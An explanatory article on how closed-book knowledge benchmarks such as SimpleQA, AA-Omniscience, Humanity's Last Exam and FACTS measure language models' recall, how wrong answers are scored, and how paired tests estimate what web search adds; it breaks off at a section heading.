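# Closed-book knowledge benchmarks when language models can search

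## Background: answering from memory and answering from sources

A closed-book benchmark is a set of factual questions that a language model must answer without documents, a search engine or any other tool. The name comes from school exams. An open-book version of the same test lets the model look things up. Most deployed models can now search the web, so the open-book version is closer to ordinary use. On many of these tests, a model answers about half the questions correctly without search and more than nine in ten with it.

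A language model can answer a factual question from memory or from sources. When it answers from memory, it uses facts stored in its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The facts it can produce this way, without a document or tool, are its parametric knowledge. When it answers from sources, a search tool adds text to the model's input alongside the question, and the model answers from that text. Closed-book tests allow only answers from memory, while search-augmented tests give the model a search tool.

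### How facts get into the weights

A language model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, start out random. During pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model works through an enormous body of text and predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. After each batch of text, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that came next slightly more probable. The model learns facts this way, without anyone entering them by hand, because they improve its predictions. For example, it predicts the word after "Dante was born in" better if its weights favour "Florence", so training adjusts them in that direction.

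A language model learns very little from seeing a fact once in training, and what it gains fades. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They took partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose training data is public, and added invented passages to the training data, including one about the fortieth government of Mars. The probability of the correct completion jumped each time the model saw a passage, then fell as training continued on ordinary text. It lost about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. If the model saw the passage again before the first gain had faded, the new gain added to what was left. Chang and colleagues infer that if a fact appears less often than some threshold, each gain disappears before the next, and longer training on the same mix of text will not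 make the model retain the fact. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter version, but versions further along in training gained no more than earlier ones.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can store and how this depends on how often it sees each fact. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of made-up people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Because the facts were random, they could calculate how much information each person carried (47.6 bits, excluding the name) and how much of it a trained model had stored. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about two bits per parameter, almost regardless of architecture. After 100 exposures, they stored about one. At two bits per parameter, one person's facts take up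 about 24 parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together. Capacity is lower with real training text because it contains junk. When seven-eighths of the text in their experiments was junk, capacity for the useful facts fell twentyfold at 100 exposures.

Estimates of the constant vary. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found about 3.6 bits per parameter on random data, while *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports 0.5 to 1. All of these experiments used artificial data and models far smaller than commercial ones. In each, doubling the number of parameters roughly doubled how much a model could memorize.

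Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute even the shape of the relationship between a model's size and the number of facts it can store. They tuned the training of tiny models much more thoroughly than earlier teams had and found that the width a model needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The total number of parameters grows faster, because in their set-up every new entity also adds a row to the embedding table, the part of the weights that turns tokens into numbers. At the largest size, that table held 99% of all parameters. Counting all parameters, they measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest datasets, which is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier figure.

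### Rare facts and model size

Some facts appear fewer than 1,000 times in real text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared a model's accuracy on questions with the number of training documents that covered each answer. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten training documents covered the answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did.

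Language models do worse on questions about obscure things, but these questions don't seem to be inherently harder, since people who could see the relevant text did best on them. Kandpal and colleagues also tested directly whether a lack of relevant training documents was the cause. They chose trivia questions at every level of frequency, deleted all the matching documents (about 30% of the corpus) and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy dropped steeply on questions that originally had many matching documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the first model had already done badly on them.

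*LMEnt* (2025), which introduces a set of tools for tracing a model's knowledge back to its pretraining data, found that how often a fact appears in that data did not alone determine whether a model learned or forgot it. When the fact first appears in training may also matter.

Larger models recall rare facts better, but accuracy improves slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend line for BLOOM models and concluded that matching people on questions about rare facts would take more than 10^18 parameters, though their introduction gives 10^15. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed and fitted the topic. Among 16 models of known size, parameter count explained 42% of the variation in reference quality, and the number of papers on the topic explained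 another 18%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 papers in the study's index.

Better training methods have not removed this limit, at least for obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open-weight models on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models plainly beat older ones of the same size on reasoning tests. If facts compressed the way reasoning skill does, accuracy on Li's questions should also have risen, by about 1.3 percentage points a month at a given size, but Li measured a gain of 0.13 points, indistinguishable from zero. A model can store a reasoning method once and use it on many problems, but it has to store the founding year of a minor museum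 separately, because that year can't be worked out from anything else.

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) compared an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, with and without written reasoning before the answer. Reasoning raised its score on TriviaQA, a collection of pub-quiz questions, from 45.2% to 60.1%, with no documents supplied in either case. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the score to 70.0%. On a much more obscure set of questions, the same training raised the score only from 3.5% to 4.1%, presumably because the model had stored few of the answers. A closed-book score is therefore a lower bound on what a model has stored, and it depends partly on how the tester asks.

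### Reading: one question through a search agent

A search agent is a model that repeatedly issues queries, opens pages and decides what to do next until it answers. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), which announced a widely used closed-book test, includes a question that illustrates this loop: which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup?

The question first goes to the harness, the software and limits around the model: its tools, its prompts, the number of steps it may take, and the length of text it may hold. The harness passes the question to the model with descriptions of two tools, one for searching and one for opening a page. The model writes a query, such as "Netherlands Argentina 2022 quarter-final goalscorers", and the harness sends it to the retriever, the component that ranks documents for a query. Here the retriever is a web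 search engine, and its datastore, the collection of documents it can return, is the public web. The datastore for a company's internal assistant might be a few thousand files.

The search returns a list of titles and snippets, which the harness adds to the model's input. Suppose the top snippet gives the score as 2–2 and mentions a penalty shoot-out. This is not enough to answer the question, since several Dutch players scored in the shoot-out. The model requests a match report, which lists goals by Wout Weghorst in the 83rd minute and the eleventh minute of stoppage time, and lists the shoot-out separately. The model answers "Wout Weghorst". If the report had been unclear, the model could have searched again, up to the harness's limit.

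The match report stays in the model's input for the length of the task, and the weights don't change. But the model also relied partly on memory when it wrote the query. It added the word "quarter-final", which wasn't in the question, and this made the query better.

Measured results can also reflect both memory and sources. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) used nanochat, a family of small models whose entire pretraining corpus is open, so they could check which answers had appeared in training. One version with 1.9 billion parameters answered 22.6% of a set of Google users' questions from memory, although the answers to all of them were in its training text. It scored 49.2% when given a passage containing the answer, and 19.4% when given an irrelevant passage, which was lower than its score with no passage. Gu and colleagues also gave the models a suitable passage for every question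 in a second set. The same model still scored higher on questions whose answers had appeared in pretraining, with 74.0% against 68.0% on the rest. The two groups of questions may differ in difficulty, so memory may not account for the whole gap.

### From reading Wikipedia to closed-book exams

Researchers worked on answering from sources first. In 2017 Danqi Chen and colleagues built a system that answered questions using all of Wikipedia. One component picked out a few articles, and a neural network then marked the words in them that answered the question. In this task, called open-domain question answering, the system gets no hint of where in the collection the answer lies.

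In February 2020, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer tested whether a language model could answer questions without a collection of documents to search, in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* They took T5, a Google model trained to fill gaps in web text, trained it further on pairs of questions and answers, and then gave it only the question. They called the task closed-book question answering, after exams that students must answer from memory. On TriviaQA, the score rose from 29.1% with 220 million parameters to 50.1% with 11 billion, and further training on filling in missing names and dates in Wikipedia text raised it to 60.5%.

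Answering from memory came close to answering from sources in accuracy. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the best T5 model scored 35.2%, against 41.5% for the best system with a retriever. On WebQuestions, T5 was marginally ahead, 42.8% to 42.4%. These results did not clearly favor either approach in 2020. But Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that relying on memory had drawbacks. Their model gave no indication of where an answer came from, it made up plausible answers when unsure, and they had no direct way to correct or delete a fact.

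Two systems from the same year kept the retriever and built it into the language model. REALM, from Kelvin Guu and colleagues at Google, trained the two together, so the model already retrieved text from Wikipedia during pretraining. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), from Patrick Lewis and colleagues, joined a retriever to a model that writes its answer freely instead of copying a span of text. Its name is now the general term for the method.

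The benchmark that became standard was nevertheless closed-book. In September 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law, and for several years announcements of new models usually included an MMLU score. Closed-book exams were appealing because anyone with the questions and the answer key could run them. They also don't depend on a search engine whose index changes every week, so scores from different years are at least roughly comparable. Most models at the time had no tools anyway. Scores also rose with model size, which laboratories were spending money to increase.

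By 2024 OpenAI was describing two older tests, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, as saturated, meaning that the best scores were so close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguished between models. Ma and Hewitt report that GPT-5.2 scored 90.8% on TriviaQA without search, though under a more lenient marking rule than the one used for T5.

### Marking short answers

T5 was scored by exact match, meaning that its answer had to equal one on the official list after capitals and punctuation were standardized. This rule is easy to apply but often unfair. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers marked wrong and found that only 62% were actually wrong. In 20 cases T5 had phrased the right answer differently, in another 20 the official list was incomplete, and 17 questions could not be answered without knowing the date or article the questioner had in mind.

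Newer tests use a second language model to grade responses. In SimpleQA, that model is given the official answer and grades each response as correct, incorrect, or not attempted. If the official answer is "Wout Weghorst", that response is correct and "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is also incorrect, because it contradicts the official answer despite the hedging. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. The answer key also has errors, and OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the 4,326 questions are flawed.

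Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so it treats wrong answers and abstentions the same way. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. The first answers 30 wrongly and declines 20, while the second answers 10 wrongly and declines 40. Both have an accuracy of 50%. To distinguish such models, AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. The rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%, for the first model and 10 out of 50, or 20%, for the second.

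A search agent may choose a different query each time it attempts a question and end up on a different page, so testers often run every question several times. Suppose an agent attempts five questions four times each and succeeds 4, 3, 1, 0 and 0 times. Its mean accuracy over the four attempts, called avg@4, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. The share of questions it solves at least once in four attempts, called pass@4, is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Someone who asks each question once should expect 40% accuracy, and could reach 60% only by asking four times and recognizing which answer is right.

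A grader marks "Wout Weghorst" correct whether the model remembered the match or had just read the report, and the answer is equally good for the person who asked. What can we still learn from a closed-book score if a search tool can supply the fact?

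## Choosing a test that fits the question

A closed-book score still shows how many facts a model can produce from memory, and some closed-book tests also show how often it invents an answer when it doesn't know one. Neither result shows how well the model can look things up. The right test therefore depends on the decision the score will inform. These are the main ones in use in late 2026:

| Test | Questions | Search allowed? | What it can help decide |
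|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 4,326 obscure facts | No | How a new model compares with models from 2024 and 2025 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 obscure facts | No | Which model recalls more general knowledge |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 facts from professional fields | No | Which model to rely on when nobody will check a source |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 2,500 expert questions | Depends on the tester | How models compare on hard academic problems |
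| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 expert questions | Depends on the tester | Whether a gain came from knowledge or from reasoning |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 hard-to-find facts | Yes | Whether a search agent can keep going until it finds something |
| FACTS | Separate memory and search sets | Only in the search set | Whether a model is weak at remembering or at searching |

### Recall of obscure facts

OpenAI built SimpleQA in 2024 to be hard for the models of the day. The people it hired wrote questions with one short answer that should not change over time. Most questions also had to draw a wrong answer from OpenAI's own GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched.

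This procedure checked the answers but not the mix of questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that 119 of the questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded. A model whose training data included one good list of Colombian towns could gain almost three percentage points. About a third of all answers were dates.

Haas and colleagues at Google cut the set to 1,000 questions. They kept one question per source page, which left 3,095, and removed near-duplicates, which left 2,664. They then dropped 809 because the source websites had opted out of AI crawling, which is unrelated to the quality of the questions. After balancing topics and answer types, they had 1,218. They discarded 145 more, mostly because sources disagreed about the answer, and finally removed 73 that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly.

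Correcting and removing bad questions made the test easier, and the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's best model, rose from 54.0 to 58.4. Removing the 73 easy questions in the last step lowered it to 55.6, close to the model's 55.1 on the original SimpleQA. Because the designers chose how hard to make the test, a score of 55 doesn't mean that a model knows 55% of any particular body of facts. The scores are useful mainly for ranking models.

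SimpleQA Verified also grades numerical answers more fairly. For a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the official answer is 8,282, and the grader now accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Some errors remain. One sample question in the paper asks for the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, but the answer listed, 33.7738, is the city's longitude. Its latitude is about 14 degrees south.

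SimpleQA Verified is the better choice for a new comparison of what models remember, and Haas and colleagues designed it for use without tools. The original SimpleQA is still useful for comparisons with older models that nobody has retested.

### Scoring wrong answers

Both versions of SimpleQA report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model attempts M of N questions and gets c right, its F1 is 2c / (N + M). The two models in the earlier example both had an accuracy of 50%. The one with 30 wrong answers has an F1 of 100/180, or 56%, and the more cautious one, with 10 wrong answers, scores only slightly higher, at 100/160, or 62.5%.

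AA-Omniscience has a harsher rule. In the original version, from November 2025, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, sorted every response into one of four classes: correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or abstained (a). For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not detailed enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. The three main measures are:

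- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A correct answer adds a point, an incorrect answer subtracts one, and a partial answer or an abstention counts as zero. The testers tell each model in advance that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

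The leaderboard at the start of November 2026 shows how much this rule can matter. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46 because it answered 22% of questions wrong. The other 10% were partial answers and abstentions. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct, was therefore 22/32, or about 69%.

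Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If c is the fraction of questions it got right, the fraction it got wrong is 0.11 × (1 − c), so c − 0.11 × (1 − c) = 0.54, and c is about 0.59. Carbon got about 59% right and just under 5% wrong, and it abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 37%. It gave fewer correct answers than Fable but scored eight points higher.

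A high net score requires correct answers as well as caution. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had an even lower hallucination rate, 4%, but was not among the top three on net score, so it scored no higher than Fable's 46. That means it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

Whether Carbon is the better model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Jackson and colleagues mention that a future version could subtract half a point for each wrong answer instead of a full one. Fable would then score 57 and Carbon about 56, nearly a tie. With a three-point penalty, Fable would score 2 and Carbon about 45. Someone who will check every answer may prefer Fable, because it gives more correct ones. Carbon looks much safer for a program that fills in a database unsupervised.

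The scoring rule also determines when a guess raises the expected score. A guess never lowers accuracy, so a developer who wants high accuracy should train the model to answer everything. Under F1, a guess helps if its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F1, so a model with an F1 of 56% gains from any guess with better than a 28% chance. Under the net score, the chance has to be above 50%. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' post announcing the test, justifies the penalty for wrong answers on the grounds that tests without one give laboratories an incentive to train models that attempt every question.

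When the test came out, most models tended to guess. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so its net score was about −10. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. This is an obvious weakness of the measure, though even the most cautious model tested attempted 42% of the questions.

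A low hallucination rate is also useful when a model can search, because a model that recognizes what it doesn't know can look it up. Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models may suit such work even if they know little. On the November figures, Carbon would flag up to 37 of every 100 questions for a search, while Fable would flag at most 10 and answer 22 others incorrectly. But this is an extrapolation, since the test has no search tool and can't show whether a model that declines a question would have searched.

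### What AA-Omniscience covers

The questions come from six broad fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose fields where people already use language models and precise facts matter. An agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources. It then revised or removed any that were ambiguous, too easy, or answerable only by someone who had the source open. For instance, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" by asking for a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

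This method makes it easy to add new questions, but the wording may suit GPT-5 and related models better than others. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States and Britain, so a good score in law is weak evidence that a model knows Brazilian law, for example.

The best model differed from field to field. When the benchmark launched, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science. For someone choosing a model for a hospital, the health score is a better guide than the overall score.

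Jackson and colleagues say the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis published with the first version were enough to estimate a model's overall score, but too few to estimate its score in a single field. Version 1.1 has its own public sample. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the public and private questions. A company can therefore get a good idea of its model's overall standing from the public questions, as long as it hasn't trained the model on them.

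Among models with published weights, accuracy rose clearly with the number of parameters, which fits the experiments on storage capacity. Larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, however, and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, had a higher net score than some larger models. In the launch results, Artificial Analysis reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat the larger Kimi K2 models on net score because it guessed less often. Accuracy is therefore the better measure for estimating how much a model has stored, or roughly how big it is. The net score depends heavily on how the developer trained the model to respond when unsure, which can change without any change in size.

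### Knowledge mixed with reasoning

Humanity's Last Exam tests knowledge and reasoning together. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected its 2,500 questions from academics. They tried each submission on leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models did badly. They also looked for questions that models could answer with search but not without it, and removed those that were easy to look up. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes the questions as ones that a quick internet search can't answer.

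Some HLE questions test only recall. One published sample is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, which most people couldn't work out if they didn't already know. But about two-fifths of the exam is mathematics, where a model mostly has to derive the answer. A model could therefore gain ten points without learning any new facts, and the overall score would not show this.

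HLE's answer key also has a serious problem. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading* reports that FutureHouse, a research laboratory, checked the biology and chemistry questions against published literature and found that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers. HLE's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully.

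The way the organizers selected questions probably made this worse. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, so the question looks hard and passes the filter. As a result, even a perfect model could score well below 100% on HLE's biology and chemistry questions. The same can happen on any test whose designers keep the questions that models get "wrong", including SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience.

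For HLE-Diamond, the HLE organizers cleaned up their original questions with help from researchers in each field and split the result into 500 knowledge questions and 500 reasoning questions. Artificial Analysis runs it without tools and reports a score for each half. If a new model improves on the reasoning half but not on the knowledge half, it probably hasn't stored much more knowledge than its predecessor. The division can't be perfectly clean, since a hard chemistry problem usually requires some chemical facts too.

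Images can distort comparisons on HLE-Diamond, where 272 of the 1,000 questions include them, about twice the share in the original exam. Artificial Analysis scores text-only models on all 1,000 questions but gives them only the text of those with images, so these models may do badly for reasons unrelated to knowledge or reasoning. For the original HLE, the company used only the 2,158 questions without images.

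### Tests of finding

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 to measure how well search agents find hard-to-find information. Its question writers started from a fact, such as the title of a scientific paper, and described it through details that are easy to confirm but that nobody would normally search for. One sample question asks for a paper from a language-processing conference held between 2018 and 2023 whose first author went to Dartmouth College as an undergraduate and whose fourth author went to the University of Pennsylvania. Checking a proposed answer takes a few minutes, but finding it without a good idea of where to look could mean going through thousands of authors' biographies.

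The writers confirmed that the models of the time couldn't answer their questions and that the answers did not appear on the first page of results for any of five simple searches. People who attempted the questions for OpenAI without AI help gave up on about 70% of them after two hours.

BrowseComp is a good test of persistence and of skill in choosing queries. It is a poor guide to ordinary use, because few people ask questions like these, and it doesn't test whether a model can write a long answer or notice that a question is ambiguous. The backwards method also means that the writer can't be sure that only one paper fits the description, so an agent may find a valid answer and still be marked wrong.

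Google's FACTS suite, from December 2025, tests memory and search separately. The parametric part has 1,052 public questions that a model must answer from memory, without tools, such as who played the harmonica on the *Rockford Files* television theme. The search part has 890 public questions, many of which require finding several facts in sequence. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three boxers at the 1960 Olympics and identifies one of them only by an opponent he defeated. Both parts also have private questions, to make it harder to train for the test. Every model gets the same search tool, so differences in search scores reflect the model more than the search engine.

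The headline FACTS score averages these parts with two others, one on questions about images and one on staying faithful to a supplied document. The separate scores are more useful for a decision about memory or search, because they show a developer whether its model trails others mainly on recall or mainly on search. But subtracting the recall score from the search score doesn't show how much search helps a model, because the two parts contain different questions.

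### Retired and trimmed tests

Testers have been dropping knowledge tests quickly as the best models saturate them. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, from its composite index in January 2026, along with a mathematics competition and a set of coding problems. AA-Omniscience was among the replacements. On September 4 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, because models had saturated it. On October 27 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond and updated AA-Omniscience to version 1.1.

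AA-Omniscience needed this revision after less than a year. Artificial Analysis removed the saturated questions and the 600 it had published, corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. The set shrank from 6,000 questions to 3,000. Most models have a lower net score on the new version because it contains fewer questions they can answer, so a chart that joined the old and new scores would show a decline that never happened. A rise between versions is safer to interpret, because the new set is harder for most models. The highest accuracy rose from 39% at launch to 68% a year later, so the leading models almost certainly recall more than they did.

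A test that no longer separates the strongest models can still be useful for weaker ones. When Ma and Hewitt trained a small open model to recall facts better, its TriviaQA score rose clearly, but its score on a set of much more obscure questions barely moved. For a model small enough to run on a phone, an old trivia test may therefore be more informative than one that Artificial Analysis has trimmed to challenge Claude and Gemini.

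## Comparing scores with and without search

In a paired test, a tester gives a model the same questions once without a search tool and once with one, to measure how much search helps.

Only the search tool should change between the two runs. If the tester also lets the model reason longer in the run with search, some of the improvement will come from the reasoning. Written reasoning alone raised the TriviaQA score of Ma and Hewitt's small model by 15 points. The grader should also stay the same, since a more lenient one in the run with search would raise that score too.

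### Counting what search recovers and what it loses

Search can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a model remembers that Wout Weghorst scored the open-play goal against Argentina. With search, it opens a page about the match, mistakes the penalties in the shoot-out for goals in open play, and answers "Teun Koopmeiners". The two total scores would hide this loss if the model gained another question elsewhere. The tester therefore needs both marks for every question. Here are made-up results for 200 questions:

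| | Right with search | Wrong with search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong closed-book | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

Closed-book accuracy, C, is 80 out of 200, or 40%. Accuracy with search, S, is 168 out of 200, or 84%. The model missed 120 questions closed-book and got 96 of them right with search, so the recovered share, g, is 80%. It lost 8 of the 80 it had known, so the lost share, h, is 10%. An abstention counts as a miss in either run. These four numbers always satisfy the same identity:

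S = C(1 − h) + (1 − C)g

The first term, C(1 − h), is the share of all questions answered correctly both with and without search, 36% in this example. The second, (1 − C)g, is the share answered correctly only with search, 48%. Together they make 84%. The identity follows by arithmetic from the four inner cells of the table, so it holds for any paired test, though it isn't a standard formula from the literature.

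Suppose a model answers a fraction C of the questions correctly without search and a fraction S with it. If search corrects a fraction g of the model's wrong answers and makes a fraction h of its correct answers wrong, the gain from search, S − C, equals (1 − C)g − Ch. A model that already knows most of the answers therefore gains fewer points than one that knows few, even if g and h are the same for both. For this reason, g is often a better measure of how well a model uses search than the gain in points.

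Developers usually publish only C and S, which set a lower limit on g but don't determine g and h. If search never spoils a right answer, h is zero and g is (S − C)/(1 − C). In the example, this lower limit is 44/60, or 73%, while the true figure is 80%. If search does spoil some right answers, it must have recovered more misses to reach the same S, so each percentage point of h adds C/(1 − C) points to g. That addition is tiny when the closed-book score is near zero, but it is 1.5 points when the score is 60%.

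Chance can also distort both shares. A model with an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, with or without search, gains nothing from search. Yet in a single pair of runs it will lose about 20% of its right answers and recover about 80% of its wrong ones. To reduce this problem, a tester can run every question several times in both conditions and look at the questions the model almost always gets right, or almost always gets wrong, closed-book. A quicker check is to repeat the closed-book run and count how many marks change by chance.

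### SimpleQA

The best-known gain from search is on SimpleQA, where GPT-4o answered about 38% of the questions from memory. In March 2025, OpenAI offered developers a version of GPT-4o with web search and reported a score of 90%. If search spoiled none of the answers GPT-4o already knew (h = 0), it recovered 52 of the 62 points that GPT-4o had missed, or 84%. If it spoiled 5% of them, the recovered share was 87%, so the estimate hardly depends on h. However, OpenAI had trained the search version separately to use search, so this was not a strict paired test.

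OpenAI built SimpleQA in a way that favours a large gain from search. It chose questions that its own models got wrong, which lowered GPT-4o's closed-book score. The question writers also found their facts by browsing the web, so each answer was on some web page when they wrote the question. The 52-point gain fairly measures how much search helps on short, obscure questions with a published answer. On questions that people ask every day, GPT-4o would have answered more correctly without search and gained less from it.

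DeepSeek and xAI later reported scores in the mid-90s for their own models with search, which leaves little room for improvement. OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and that person matched the official answers 94.4% of the time. About half of the mismatches came from faults in the questions, and the rest from mistakes by the person or the grader. A model with search that scores 95% has done about as well as a careful human, and a difference of one or two points between two such models means very little.

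### Questions about recent events

A more careful comparison comes from August 2026. Braintrust, a company that sells software for testing AI systems, gave four models 1,329 questions about events between May and December 2025. One question asks how many seats a party won nationwide in Iraq's 2025 election, but identifies the party only as the one that won the most seats in Nineveh province. Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) reports results without search and with the same search product, from the vendor You.com, for every model. The last column of this table gives the recovered share on the assumption that h is zero:

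| Model | Without search | With search | Gain in points | Lowest possible g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 2.8% | 79.2% | 76.4 | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.1% | 80.7% | 72.6 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.7% | 79.2% | 54.5 | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.7% | 84.8% | 34.1 | 69% |

The gap between the best and worst models was 47.9 points without search and 5.6 points with it. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest in both cases, but with search DeepSeek V4 Flash overtook Claude Sonnet 5, which had answered three times as many questions correctly without it. Someone choosing among these models by their closed-book scores would have relied on a difference that mostly disappeared once the models could search. DeepSeek's model was also the cheapest of the four with search, at 1.6 cents a question compared with 7.5 cents for Claude.

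GPT-5.6 Terra has the highest score with search but the lowest figure in the last column. One likely reason is that the models missed different questions without search. GLM-5.2 missed nearly everything, including many questions that a single search could answer. GPT already knew a good number of those, so the questions it missed were probably harder on average. The difference could also come from right answers that GPT lost when it searched. If search spoiled 9% of the answers GPT knew, its recovered share would be 79%, the same as GLM's. GLM had so few right answers to lose that its g must be between 79% and 81%, whatever h is.

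The gain also depended on how old the events were. GPT's closed-book accuracy was 64% on events from May 2025 but 34% on events from December, while its accuracy with search stayed roughly level. Search therefore added 53 points on events that were eight or nine months old when the test ran, and 18 points on events that were 14 to 16 months old. The model, the search tool and the style of question were the same in both cases. A benchmark of recent news partly measures how recent a model's training data is, and the average gain from search will shrink as models are trained on later text, unless someone keeps adding new questions.

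Braintrust published net gains, so g and h remain unknown, but other data it published show that the results on many questions can change while the total score stays nearly the same. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.2% with You.com and 78.8% with Anthropic's built-in search. It got 102 questions right only with You.com and 96 others right only with the built-in tool, so 15% of the questions had different outcomes. Some of these would probably have changed between two identical runs as well. Still, a small net effect doesn't show that search left individual answers unchanged.

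A paired test also needs a check that the model searched. Braintrust logged every query and found that models with access to search answered without using it in 126 of 13,290 cases, 119 of them Claude's. These cases were under 1% of the total and barely affected the scores. The share could be much higher on questions where a model's confidence is high, and the "with search" column would then include some closed-book answers.

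### Models too small to use what they find

If search almost closes the gap between strong and weak models, the smallest models may gain the most. Gu and colleagues concluded this in NanoKnow, their study of small models with open training data, though they gave the models a passage containing the answer instead of having them search. On the Google users' questions, the passage multiplied accuracy by an average of 2.4 for models with 561 million parameters, 2.1 for those with 1.9 billion and 1.9 for those with 2.2 billion.

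In percentage points, the order is nearly reversed. The smallest models gained one point, from about 0.9% to 1.9%, while both larger sizes gained about 25. If the models still answered correctly every question they got right without the passage, then the passage let the smallest models answer 1% of the questions they had missed, and the larger ones about a third. The gap between the smallest and largest models grew from 27 points to about 50.

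The smallest models couldn't use the text. Gu and colleagues also gave the models human-written questions from SQuAD, along with the Wikipedia passages the questions were about. The smallest models answered between 4% and 8% correctly, and the largest between 75% and 78%. Search can therefore widen the gap between models that differ in reading ability, even though it narrows differences in knowledge. The four models in Braintrust's test could all read a news report and extract a number from it, so their scores were close once they had the same reports.

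Among models that can make use of a passage, search helps most with rare facts. Gu and colleagues sorted the questions by how many training documents contained the answer. For the two larger model sizes, closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high when the answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in one to five. When the models had a passage, accuracy still rose with frequency but more slowly, especially on SQuAD. This fits the large gain on SimpleQA, where nearly all the facts are obscure.

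### Humanity's Last Exam

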